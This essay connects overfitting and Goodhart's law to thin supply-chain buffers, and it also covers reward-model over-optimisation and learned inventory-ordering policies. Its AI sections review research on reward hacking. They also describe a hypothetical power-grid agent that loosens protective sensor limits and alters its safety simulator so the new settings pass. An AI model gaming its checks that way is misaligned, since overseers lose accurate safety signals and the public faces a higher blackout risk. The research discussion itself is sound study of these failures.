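The corn blight of 1970 fits the second explanation better, because seed companies saved the cost of removing tassels while farmers lost the corn. The shared gene may still have been worth using for companies and farmers taken together. If a $1 billion epidemic had a 5% chance of happening each year, the expected loss was $50 million a year, and the gene was worth using only if it saved the two groups more than that in total. One could check this against the wages that companies would otherwise have paid for removing tassels.

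Which explanation is right also depends on what the companies knew. Internal records that confirmed the Iowa farmers' allegation would support the second explanation, while records with no mention of disease would suggest that the companies had looked only at the cost of seed. The companies went back to removing tassels after the epidemic, but they had reason to do so whether they had overlooked the risk or had left it to their customers, because few farmers would have bought the susceptible seed again.

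## How far the comparison with overfitting holds

A manager who plans from ten quiet years and ends up with no buffer has made much the same mistake as a statistician who fits a curve too closely to a few points. In simple cases, statisticians can calculate how much harm this overfitting does. Some of what they know may also apply to lean firms, if those firms fail in the same way.

### Training loss and test loss

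Machine-learning researchers measure a model's errors with a loss, such as the average squared difference between its predictions and the true values. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to minimise the loss on the training data. Researchers then calculate the test loss, which is the loss on data they kept out of training.

The test loss is usually higher than the training loss. Training data contain a real pattern mixed with accidents such as measurement errors. A model can lower its training loss by fitting either, but only the pattern recurs in new data.

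We can calculate the gap in simple cases. Suppose we fit a linear model with *p* parameters to *n* observations, each with a random error of variance 1, and some setting of the parameters matches the true pattern exactly. If we choose the parameters that minimise the mean squared error, this training loss averages 1 − *p*/*n*. On fresh measurements of the same *n* cases, the loss averages 1 + *p*/*n*.

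| Parameters | Observations | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| 9 | 100 | 0.91 | 1.09 |

Someone who knew the true pattern would have an average loss of 1 on both the training data and new data. Each extra parameter fits more of the errors in the training data, which lowers the model's loss there and raises it on new data. With ten times as much training data, the gap between the two losses shrinks to a tenth.

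Here even the smallest model can match the pattern. In practice, a model may be too simple to do so, and then extra parameters help at first. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the classical picture, in which the test loss follows a U-shaped curve, falling as the model becomes flexible enough to capture the pattern and rising once it starts to capture noise.

### Sohl-Dickstein's argument

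In *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2022) argued that overfitting also happens in schools, governments and economies. He starts with a program that labels images. Its designer wants it to label new images accurately but has to train it on other images. The usual training methods also can't optimise accuracy directly, so the designer substitutes a related objective. Both the training data and the objective are therefore proxies. At first, training improves performance on both the proxy and the goal. Later, performance on the goal stops improving, and with still more training it often gets worse.

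Sohl-Dickstein calls this last stage the strong version of Goodhart's law. In this version, optimising a measure effectively leaves the thing it was meant to measure much worse than if people had done nothing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" for a milder case, in which more optimisation does harm but may still leave people better off than at the start.

One example in Sohl-Dickstein's post is paying researchers for each publication, which leads to incorrect or trivial papers. The post also lists things that people are getting more efficient at, including "reducing slack in supply chains". It suggests that early gains in most of these were broadly beneficial and that going too far could be very harmful. But it gives no evidence about supply chains and doesn't explain how the law would apply to them.

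A figure in the post shows three models fitted to the same ten points. The 4-parameter model follows the points smoothly but can't pass through all of them. The 10-parameter model passes through all ten, but only by swinging wildly elsewhere, so it would predict an eleventh point very badly. The 10,000-parameter model also passes through all ten and is smooth in between.

A line that fits two measurements exactly can be far wrong elsewhere. Suppose the true value is 5 everywhere, and we measure 5.1 at *x* = 1 and 4.9 at *x* = 1.1. A line has two parameters, just enough to fit both measurements, but it must fall by 2 for each unit of *x*, so at *x* = 10 it predicts −12.9. A model with many more parameters could fit both measurements with a small local bend and stay near 5 everywhere else.

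### A quiet decade as training data

The terms of machine learning translate fairly easily to the factory that faces a six-week stoppage.

| In machine learning | In a firm | In the stoppage example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past years | Ten years without a stoppage |
| Model | Stock policy | No safety stock |
| Training loss | Average yearly cost on the record | 0 |
| Test data | The next decade | Ten years, each with a 4% chance of a stoppage |
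| Test loss | Expected yearly cost in the next decade | 9.6 |

With six weeks of cover, both costs are 6. Holding no stock therefore looks cheaper by 6 but is really more expensive by 3.6. Like an overfitted model, the manager's choice also depends heavily on luck, because a single stoppage in the record would have changed it from zero weeks to six.

But this manager chooses only one number, while overfitting usually comes from having too many numbers to adjust. *What is overfitting?* (2021) distinguishes two definitions that researchers often mix up. Under the first, a model overfits when its training error differs greatly from its test error, and under the second, when a simpler model would do better on new cases. The factory meets only the first definition, since holding six weeks of stock is no simpler than holding none.

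A firm can meet both if it tunes its stocks supplier by supplier. Suppose it has 1,000 suppliers, each with the factory's costs and an independent 4% risk. If the firm chooses the stock level that would have cost least over each supplier's past ten years, it will hold no stock for about 665 suppliers and six weeks' stock for the rest. Over those ten years, this policy would have cost an average of 2 a year per supplier, compared with 6 for holding six weeks' stock for every supplier. In the next decade, however, the tuned policy costs 8.4 a year per supplier, while the uniform policy still costs 6. The firm could have found the better policy by pooling its records, which contain about 400 stoppages in 10,000 supplier-years. The uniform policy would do less well if some suppliers were much safer than others.

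Without comparable suppliers, the firm would need a very long record. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, sets out a standard guarantee on the gap. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + Δ × √((ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of independent observations, Δ is the range of possible losses, and *P* is the weight given to the chosen option before anyone looked at the data. The weights add up to at most 1, so when there are very many options, each usually has a small *P* and a weaker guarantee.

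Suppose the manager gives equal weight to the 13 policies from zero to twelve weeks of cover. A year can cost anything from 0 to 240. After ten quiet years, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that holding no stock costs less than about 127 a year. The manager would need about 4,450 quiet years to bring that limit down to 6, the cost of six weeks of cover.

This formula requires more data than necessary here because it covers almost any kind of loss. But even a calculation specific to events that either happen or don't requires about 120 years without an event, more than any manager has, to rule out with 95% confidence an annual risk above the break-even level of 2.5%.

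Keeping back some of the data for testing does not solve the problem either. A manager with twenty years of records could choose a policy using the first ten and test it on the other ten. But there is a 44% chance that none of the twenty years had a disruption, in which case a policy of holding no stock would pass the test.

### Whether over-optimisation is worse than doing nothing

For a factory, doing nothing means keeping the stock it already has. If it starts with eight weeks of cover and cuts to zero, its expected annual cost rises from 8 to 9.6. If it starts with twelve weeks, the same cut lowers the cost from 12 to 9.6. Both factories have cut past the best level of six weeks, but only the one that started with eight would have been better off keeping its stock. The strong version therefore holds only for factories that start with less than 9.6 weeks of cover.

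The harm also has a limit, because a factory's stock can't fall below zero. In this example, its expected cost never exceeds 9.6. In machine learning, by contrast, Sohl-Dickstein writes that the goal often diverges towards infinity, as the prediction of a badly fitted line does when *x* grows.

Even in machine learning, an overfitted model can be much better than none. Overfitting tends to be worst near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit its training data exactly. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a network near this threshold correctly labelled about 27.6% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. That is poor, but random guessing would get 10%.

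Strong optimisation of a measure sometimes does little harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined over 100 competitions on Kaggle, a platform where contestants build models to predict data they can't see. Contestants could repeatedly test their models on the same hidden data and see their scores on a public ranking, while the final ranking used fresh data. Despite the repeated testing, the analysis found little evidence of substantial overfitting. These results are evidence against Goodhart's law being universal, but they are weaker evidence about rare shocks, because a competition's hidden data usually contain many examples of whatever the models have to predict.

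### Shocks of a new kind

The example so far has assumed that the yearly risk of a stoppage is 4% in the next decade, as it was in the last. The record misled the manager only because it was short. Statisticians call this sampling error, and more years of data would usually correct it. A hundred-year record would have less than a 2% chance of containing no stoppage.

When the risk itself has changed, more years of data from before the change don't help and can make decisions worse. Suppose a supplier's risk of a stoppage has always been 1% a year, and then the supplier moves to a flood plain, where it is 4%. Holding no stock was right before the move, because it cost 2.4 a year and six weeks of cover cost 6, but it is wrong afterwards. A manager who goes by the last ten years has about a 10% chance of holding six weeks of stock when the supplier moves, because the record may happen to include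 a stoppage. With 200 years of records, the chance is less than 2%, because the longer record gives a more accurate estimate of the old risk.

This is distribution shift, and a low test loss doesn't protect against it, because the test data come from the same past as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) stress in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that even excellent training and test results guarantee nothing once the process that generates the data has changed. The lack of a mathematical guarantee doesn't mean that a system will fail, since a stock policy that suits a 4% risk, for example, still suits a 5% one.

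*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that models will keep failing on unfamiliar cases however large they and their datasets become, because a finite set of examples fits many rules besides the correct one. Its example is a vision model that learns to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them and may fail when an insect sits on something else. Similarly, a buyer may think a supplier delivers on time because it is well run, when the real reason is that the river beside it hasn't flooded. Both explanations fit every delivery so far, and the buyer could tell which was right only if the river flooded.

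A firm can also cause the shift through its own decisions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation, which estimates values between known points, and extremal failure to extrapolation, which goes beyond them. A buyer misled by a lucky score among a hundred ordinary bids is still within the familiar range. A manager who cuts stock below any level the firm has tried is extrapolating, even if the suppliers haven't changed.

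Real shocks fall on both sides of this distinction. Fires close factories every year, so a firm that has never lost a supplier to fire can learn from other firms' records. The corn blight of 1970 was closer to a shift. Race T was new to American fields, so ten more harvests like those of the early 1960s would only have made the Texas cytoplasm look safer.

Another limitation of test loss is that it is an average. Landgrebe and Smith cite a gamble, described by Peters, that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, but a win and a loss together leave a player with 90% of the original stake. After 20 rounds, average wealth is about 2.7 times the original stake, while the typical player has about a third of it. A few very lucky players account for the difference. If each stoppage costs a firm a share of its capital,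 a policy can do well on average across many firms and still slowly ruin most of them.

### Why very large models can overfit less

The U-shaped curve describes only models below the interpolation threshold. As a model grows beyond it, the test loss often falls again, a pattern called double descent. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy rose from 27.6% near the threshold to 72.0% for the largest networks.

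*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a model at the threshold has just enough freedom to fit the sample, so small errors in the data can greatly change its predictions. A much larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training may find a smooth fit. A larger model is not always better, however. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that whether overfitting does harm depends on the amount of data and on how strong the signal is compared with the noise.

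Wilson argues that none of this is unique to neural networks, and traces double descent back to work from at least 1989. In one demonstration, he fits a polynomial with powers of *x* up to 150 and adds a penalty that rises with the power. The polynomial can fit pure noise exactly, yet it fits simple data with a simple curve. The penalty prevents overfitting by favouring the simplest curve among those that fit the data.

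It is hard to find anything similar in a firm. When many curves fit the data perfectly, choosing the smoothest does not raise the training loss. But on a record with no disruptions, holding six weeks of stock costs 6 and holding none costs 0, so a larger planning department or better software would only find the zero-stock policy sooner.

Two suppliers in different regions sometimes quote the same price, and a firm can then split its order between them at no extra cost and be better protected. But once the second supplier costs slightly more, a firm that looks only at recorded cost will drop it. Sohl-Dickstein lists greater capability as one remedy for overfitting, but calls it "a terrible idea" to make institutions better at pursuing the wrong goals.

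### Suppliers and rivals respond

A training set stays the same however long a model trains on it, but people react to a firm's policy. At Kraft Heinz, the buyers and some suppliers recorded savings that didn't exist. Rivals can also make a policy fail without deceiving anyone. Suppose a factory keeps no stock because, whenever a delivery has failed, it has been able to buy 100 spare parts a week on the open market. Nine rivals notice the saving and do the same. If one storm then stops deliveries to all ten, they have to share those 100 parts, and each gets only ten a week. The factory's record was accurate, but it stopped being a good guide once other firms copied its policy.

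Some machine-learning systems change the data on which they are later judged. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system whose recommendations gradually changed what its user liked, and found that over-optimising the system's score could do harm. They argue that tests on fixed data can't detect this feedback. Maier and colleagues also discuss such systems, but leave them out of their main argument because the research is still at an early stage. These systems resemble a firm among suppliers and rivals more closely than a curve fitted to ten points does.

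### Whether overfitting and Goodhart's law are the same

Sohl-Dickstein presents overfitting as the machine-learning name for a much wider phenomenon, but distinguishes it from the strong version of Goodhart's law in a note to the post. Overfitting means only that the proxy does better than the goal, while the strong version requires the goal to get worse in absolute terms. The 1,000-supplier firm's tuned policy, for example, is overfitted because there is a gap of 6.4 between its recorded and expected cost, but it is still an improvement if the firm previously held twelve weeks of stock for every supplier.

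Others treat overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests that the proxy is the score on a finite set of examples, while the true goal also includes performance on other examples. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also regard overfitting as an instance of the law, but they concede that their analysis doesn't explain it. They note that classical theory failed to predict double descent.

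Some failures covered by Goodhart's law are not overfitting, because they have nothing to do with a finite sample. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases in which people exploit a measure for their own ends, and a longer record of data would not have stopped the buyers at Kraft Heinz from doing this.

Researchers sometimes use "overfitting" for this kind of failure too. Landgrebe and Smith describe a study by Singh and colleagues of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between the answers of two language models. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Singh and colleagues called this overfitting to the ranking, though part of the cause was the companies' own strategy. When "overfitting" is used this broadly, it means nearly the same thing as Goodhart's law, and readers can no longer tell from the word whether more data would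 help.

In the narrower sense, overfitting describes a manager who relies on a short record, and perhaps a firm that tunes its stock of each part separately. It doesn't describe the firms in Elliott and colleagues' network model, because they already know the probabilities.

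## Proxy rewards in AI systems, including those that order stock

Over-optimisation is much easier to measure in AI than in supply chains. A factory can't rerun the past ten years with more stock to see what it would have gained, but AI researchers can train the same model many times, stop at different points, and check its answers against a second score not used in training.

### How a learned reward works

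To make a language model more helpful, developers usually show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. If it gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is usually

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

so a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance.

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In a simpler method, best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score, without changing the language model.

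The score is a proxy because the reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and because people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model learned to keep apologising, and the training collapsed.

### The rise and fall of the true score

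In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used the preferences of a large "gold" reward model as the true goal, because having people judge every answer would be too expensive. They trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of the gold model's choices, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the optimised model gives every answer as often as the original did, and grows as the model shifts towards answers the original rarely gave. It is the sum of *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*) over all answers, where *P* is an answer's new probability and *Q* is its old one. For best-of-*n* sampling, it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

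The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score *R* well:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The original model's score counts as zero. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both values differ between the two methods. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-*n* score peaks at *d* = 2, when *n* is about 150. It falls back to zero at *d* = 4, which would take about 24 million answers to each question. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

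Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. If the proxy's only error were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would never fall, so Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, longer answers may be better in the training data, but not beyond a certain length.

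An imperfect proxy does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same constant to every score still ranks all answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation selects.

### Measurements from 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They wanted to know how much more optimisation a proxy can bear when it learns from more data. In their theory, the largest possible gain in the gold score grows roughly as

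√(the smaller of ln *M* and *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence. The reason is similar to that for the buyer with a hundred bids. The best of *N* draws from a bell curve grows only as about √(2 ln *N*), and *M* comparisons can cover at most 2*M* answers. Once *K* exceeds about ln *M*, further optimisation can't add to this maximum and may lower the gold score.

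The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*). For the smallest proxy, √(ln *M*) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, and ln *M* accounted for 99.0%. With either fit, the returns to data diminish quickly. Increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(ln *M*) by only 1.4.

Cruder rewards fail more severely. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer legal questions, rewarding only citations, legal jargon and length. The reward rose steadily, while the share of yes-or-no questions that the model answered correctly fell from 50% to 7%. By then, the model mostly gave no answer. Its text had grown to the length limit, which often cut off the final line, where the answer belonged. The reward ignored correctness by design, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often developers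 make such a mistake.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a failure in a model that searches for information. Its reward included points for searching, for citations that looked well grounded and for using the right format. The reward rose during training, but the share of held-out questions the model answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Developers can collect new human judgements and retrain the reward model as the language model changes. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. The paper also reports that reward models that reason before giving a score do better in validation tests, but often lose this advantage when developers train a language model against them. A good test result is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will withstand optimisation.

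The models that wrote the answers in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues and by Sahoo and Shenk had at most 8 billion parameters, so we can't tell from these results how common over-optimisation is in the largest commercial systems.

### When staying close to the original model doesn't help

Developers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward to keep the model close to the original, where the reward model is more reliable. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and that it did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model.

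Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely if errors in the reward have a heavy tail. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error. A model could raise its average score by 10 by giving answers with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases, or above 10,000 in 0.1%. The larger the errors, the fewer answers have to change. The table shows the KL divergence for a heavy tail, where the original chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³, and for a light tail, where it is e^(−*x*).

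| Errors above | Share of answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, enormous errors are so rare to begin with that the model incurs a large penalty for producing them. With the heavy tail, it can get the same increase in score with almost no penalty. In the last row, 99.9% of its answers come from the same distribution as before, so their average quality has hardly changed.

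The proof shows that such a model exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, and both seemed to have light tails. They then searched for text that one of these models would give an unusually high score. If 1% of answers had used the highest-scoring text they found, the average reward would have risen by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of about 13.

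Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the falling gold scores. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, so the answers with the most inflated scores tend to be bad. The factory has the same problem below six weeks of cover, where each cut that improves the accounts also adds to the expected loss.

A rare supply loss is like a heavy-tailed error in that a small change can have a huge effect. A firm might let its managers change only 0.1% of its purchases each year, but they could use that allowance to drop the only alternative source of a $5 bracket. Unlike the extreme error, however, a future stoppage doesn't improve the score that anyone is optimising.

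Developers can prevent the heavy-tail failure by capping the reward. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap does harm when the real outcomes have a heavy tail. For instance, a capped reward gives a share-trading program no more incentive to avoid a huge loss than a moderately large one. Similarly, a manager whose worst penalty is losing a year's bonus loses no more from a six-week stoppage than from a two-week one.

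### Highly capable agents with a fixed reward

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, considers what happens when the optimiser is extremely capable. In their model, an agent knows exactly how its actions affect the world and chooses the actions that maximise a proxy reward. The paper defines the status quo as the best result possible without any knowledge of the world or of what people want. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A result is catastrophic if its true value is below a threshold *V*, set between the value of the status quo and that of the much worse result of skilfully pursuing a random goal.

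To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true goal:

(1/*p*) × *D*(*V*, *v*)

Here *p* is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and *v* is slightly above the average true value of pursuing a random goal. *D* is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability *V* and one that does so with probability *v*.

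If *V* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, and the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used had 300,000 choices. The real shortfall would be smaller, because a reward model built on a language model already contains some information about what people want, which the language model learned from its training text.

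The bound is this large mainly because the theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned that one blackout is bad would then know nothing more about a slightly different blackout. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value. They argue that *p* would stay tiny if outcomes within a group tend to be possible or impossible together. But some groups may be very broad, such as all the ways a power grid could keep running safely. If a capable agent could reach such a group half the time, and nothing else changed, the requirement would fall from 4 billion bits to 8 bits.

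The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about the world, so nobody can correct it later. The reward must depend only on outcomes, which rules out training an agent to imitate human actions, and the agent must maximise it. Marklund and colleagues note that today's AI systems usually stop learning before people use them and don't explicitly maximise a reward in use, although some researchers worry that they may behave as if they did.

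In one hypothetical example, an electricity company rewards an agent for having few outages and for passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that the new settings pass. The company has fewer outages, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

A second theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, supports limited optimisation. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and optimisation level improves on the status quo, as long as some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't show that every proxy can do this, or when to stop optimising.

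### Learned policies for ordering stock

A standard ordering rule such as (*s*, *S*) waits until stock falls to *s* and then orders enough to bring it back to *S*. A learned policy can also use information about promotions, seasons and recent sales. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) found that learned policies beat standard rules even when the rules had the exact distribution of demand. But that distribution never changed, so the test did not cover a shift in demand.

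The largest practical test comes from Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2025 a single learned policy was ordering all the products that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall platform. The policy's objective combines the stockout rate (the share of days that end with a product sold out) and the turnover time (average stock divided by average daily sales). In one set of tests, the objective gave a 1 percentage point fall in the stockout rate about the same weight as a 2-day fall in turnover time.

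For those tests, Xie and colleagues trained the policy on 90 days of records for 50,000 products and tested it on 5,000 product records from several months later. The policy did best when they built in a standard principle: set a target for total stock and order enough to reach it. Without this principle and a second built-in rule, the stockout rate was 10 percentage points higher and stock stayed in the warehouse 6 days longer.

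In a 2024 pilot on imported products, the policy reduced the stockout rate by 0.83% and turnover time by 9.5 days. Alibaba had picked products with unusually large problems, which might have improved anyway. In a wider rollout in April 2025, turnover time was 1 day shorter for imported products and 2 days shorter for domestic ones than in a simulation of the old policies, with no clear difference in stockouts.

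During training, the program replays past demand, but every simulated delivery arrives after a fixed time, typically 5 or 7 days, so training can't include a supplier's closure. Xie and colleagues warn that the policy may hold too little stock if real delivery times are highly random, though they take its success in live use as a sign that the simple model is good enough. Live deliveries did vary, but none of these results measures what happens when a supplier stops delivering for weeks.

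Adding closures to the simulation might not change the policy much. With a 4% yearly chance of a six-week stoppage, a product without a buffer would be sold out for an extra 0.46% of days on average. At the exchange rate used in the tests, preventing that is worth about 1 day of turnover time, but a six-week buffer adds 42 days. Going without the buffer may be the right choice for a shop, which can keep selling everything else, but the same objective would be badly wrong for a factory that needs every part.

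Other studies vary demand and delivery times more. Haines and L. (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control under Regime-Switching Demand*, simulated demand that switches between two hidden levels. A policy with memory of past demand beat both an (*s*, *S*) rule and a learned policy that used only a fixed window of recent data. Its advantage over the fixed-window policy grew from nothing with immediate delivery to a factor of 2.17 at a lead time of ten days. But the simulation included only those two levels of demand, so the result doesn't show how the policy would perform at a level it hadn't been trained on.

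*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested general language models that had no special training in ordering stock. Its 1,320 cases include sudden changes in demand, random delivery times and orders that never arrive. The objective was profit, and the models began each case with only five past demand figures. The standard rule scored 0.445, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494, and Gemini with the rule's advice scored 0.538.

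The language models were better at detecting changes in demand and lost orders, which the standard rule ignores. The rule did better when delivery times were long and fixed, partly because the models failed to track orders already on their way. *SabreAgent* (2026) reports that, in the artificial cases, Gemini with the rule's advice scored 0.84 with immediate delivery, 0.54 with a fixed delay of four periods, and 0.41 with random delays and lost orders. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since even a perfect policy can't always score 1 when deliveries take time. A lost order is also a much milder shock than a long closure.

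### Whether firms would make the same mistakes

If many firms used the same model, they might all make the same mistake at once, such as ordering too little, much as corn plants with the same gene all caught the same blight. Suppose ten retailers buy from one wholesaler. If their ordering errors are independent, the errors partly cancel out, as good and bad harvests do among countries that trade with one another. If all ten order too much at once, the wholesaler may run out.

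Some indirect evidence suggests that models share weaknesses. *AIM-Bench* (2025) found that most of the language models it tested had ordering biases also seen in human managers, such as staying too close to average demand or chasing the latest sales. Because managers already have these biases, replacing them with AI would not necessarily make firms' errors more alike. Firms would also give a model different data and costs.

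Alibaba used to train separate models for different groups of products, which took much more work to maintain. It now uses a single policy for more than a million combinations of product and warehouse, so a fault in that policy could affect all of them. Alibaba retrains the policy about every six weeks, which could correct a fault that appears in recent sales, but not one that only a supplier's closure would reveal.

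People who check the orders may catch some errors. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, Baek and colleagues found that people who made the final decision with a language model's advice scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the model alone. Some noticed lost orders that the model had missed. But each participant managed a separate simulated business, so the experiment doesn't show whether human checks would stop many firms from running short at the same time. To test that, researchers could put many simulated firms through the same supply shock, first with one shared model and then with several different ones.

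## Ways to build robustness into the objective, and what they cost

When protection against rare shocks counts only as a cost, managers have reason to remove it, and ordering software that minimises cost tends to remove it too. A firm can change what it minimises, test its plans against closures that aren't in its records, or limit how far anyone may cut that protection. Governments can also change who pays when supply fails.

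### Averaging over the worst years

If a six-week stoppage costs the factory 20 for each week its buffer doesn't cover, minimising average cost leads it to hold no buffer, even if a single loss of 120 would bankrupt it. Its owners can prevent this by also judging each plan by its worst years.

One common measure of this kind is value at risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) define the 95% value at risk as the lowest amount that losses have a 95% chance of not exceeding. This measure doesn't help the factory, which has a 96% chance of losing nothing in a given year if it holds no stock. Its value at risk is therefore zero, and would still be zero if a stoppage cost a million.

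Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, so it rises with the size of those losses. The factory has a stoppage in 4% of years, so the worst 5% of years include that 4% and another 1% without a stoppage. With no stock, the average loss across them is (4 × 120 + 1 × 0) ÷ 5 = 96. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the measure to cases like this, in which losses take only a few separate values.

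| Weeks of cover | Expected annual cost | Cost in a year with a stoppage | Average cost in the worst 5% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 120 | 96 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 63 | 51 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A firm that minimises CVaR chooses six weeks of cover and pays on average 1.2 a year more than it would with no cover. Six weeks is also the best choice if the firm minimises a weighted average of expected cost and CVaR, even if CVaR has only slightly more than about 1.3% of the weight.

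Large firms can calculate CVaR for many suppliers at once because of a convenient formula. With *L* for the loss and *q* for the share of worst cases,

CVaR = the minimum over *a* of *a* + E[max(*L* − *a*, 0)] ÷ *q*

For the factory with no stock, the minimum is 4.8 ÷ 0.05 = 96, at *a* = 0. If costs are linear, a standard linear programme can optimise *a* and the stock levels together.

CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases, still depends on an estimate of the risk. An estimate based only on ten years without a stoppage would put the loss at zero in every case, so CVaR would be zero too. But a manager who is willing to guess the chance of a stoppage can be much less accurate with CVaR than with expected cost. The buffer is worth holding on expected cost only if the yearly chance is above 5%, while on CVaR the threshold is 0.25%, or one stoppage in 400 years.

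The same insensitivity can make CVaR wasteful. If the true chance is 0.3%, the buffer costs 6 a year and prevents an average loss of only 0.36. A firm can also waste money by applying CVaR to each supplier separately. Suppose it has 1,000 independent suppliers whose losses simply add up. Good and bad luck then mostly cancel out, and the average loss per supplier over the firm's worst years falls from 96 to about 6.4. If one event can stop all the suppliers, that average is 96 again.

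### Planning for a range of outcomes

In robust optimisation, the planner sets a range for each uncertain quantity, without assigning probabilities, and picks the plan with the best worst-case result within those ranges. If a stoppage can last anywhere from zero to six weeks, the worst case costs 120 with no stock and 6 with six weeks of stock, so the planner chooses six weeks. If the range extends to 26 weeks, the planner chooses 26 weeks of stock, which costs 26 a year.

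Preparing for every worst case at once is usually too expensive. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim let the planner choose how many uncertain quantities the plan should assume may take their worst values at once. This number, Γ, is called the budget of uncertainty, and it ranges from 0, where the planner assumes every quantity will be as expected, to the total number of uncertain quantities, where the planner assumes they will all take their worst values. The price of robustness is how much worse the protected plan does than the unprotected one when everything goes as expected.

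Suppose a firm has 20 suppliers, each with an independent 4% chance of closing in any year. An outside workshop can make any of their parts and charges 6 a year for each closed supplier it stands ready to replace.

| Closures the firm prepares for | Yearly price | Chance of more closures than that |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 56% |
| 1 | 6 | 19% |
| 2 | 12 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 18 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 120 | 0% |

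Preparing for three closures costs 15% as much as preparing for all 20 and leaves a risk of less than 1%. The saving is greater in larger systems. Bertsimas and Sim proved that if *n* quantities vary independently and symmetrically around their expected values, a plan that protects against Γ of them taking their worst values has a chance of at most e^(−Γ²/(2*n*)) of breaking a given limit. Protecting against 30 of 100 such quantities keeps this chance to at most about 1.1%. With 10,000 quantities, protecting against 300 gives the same bound.

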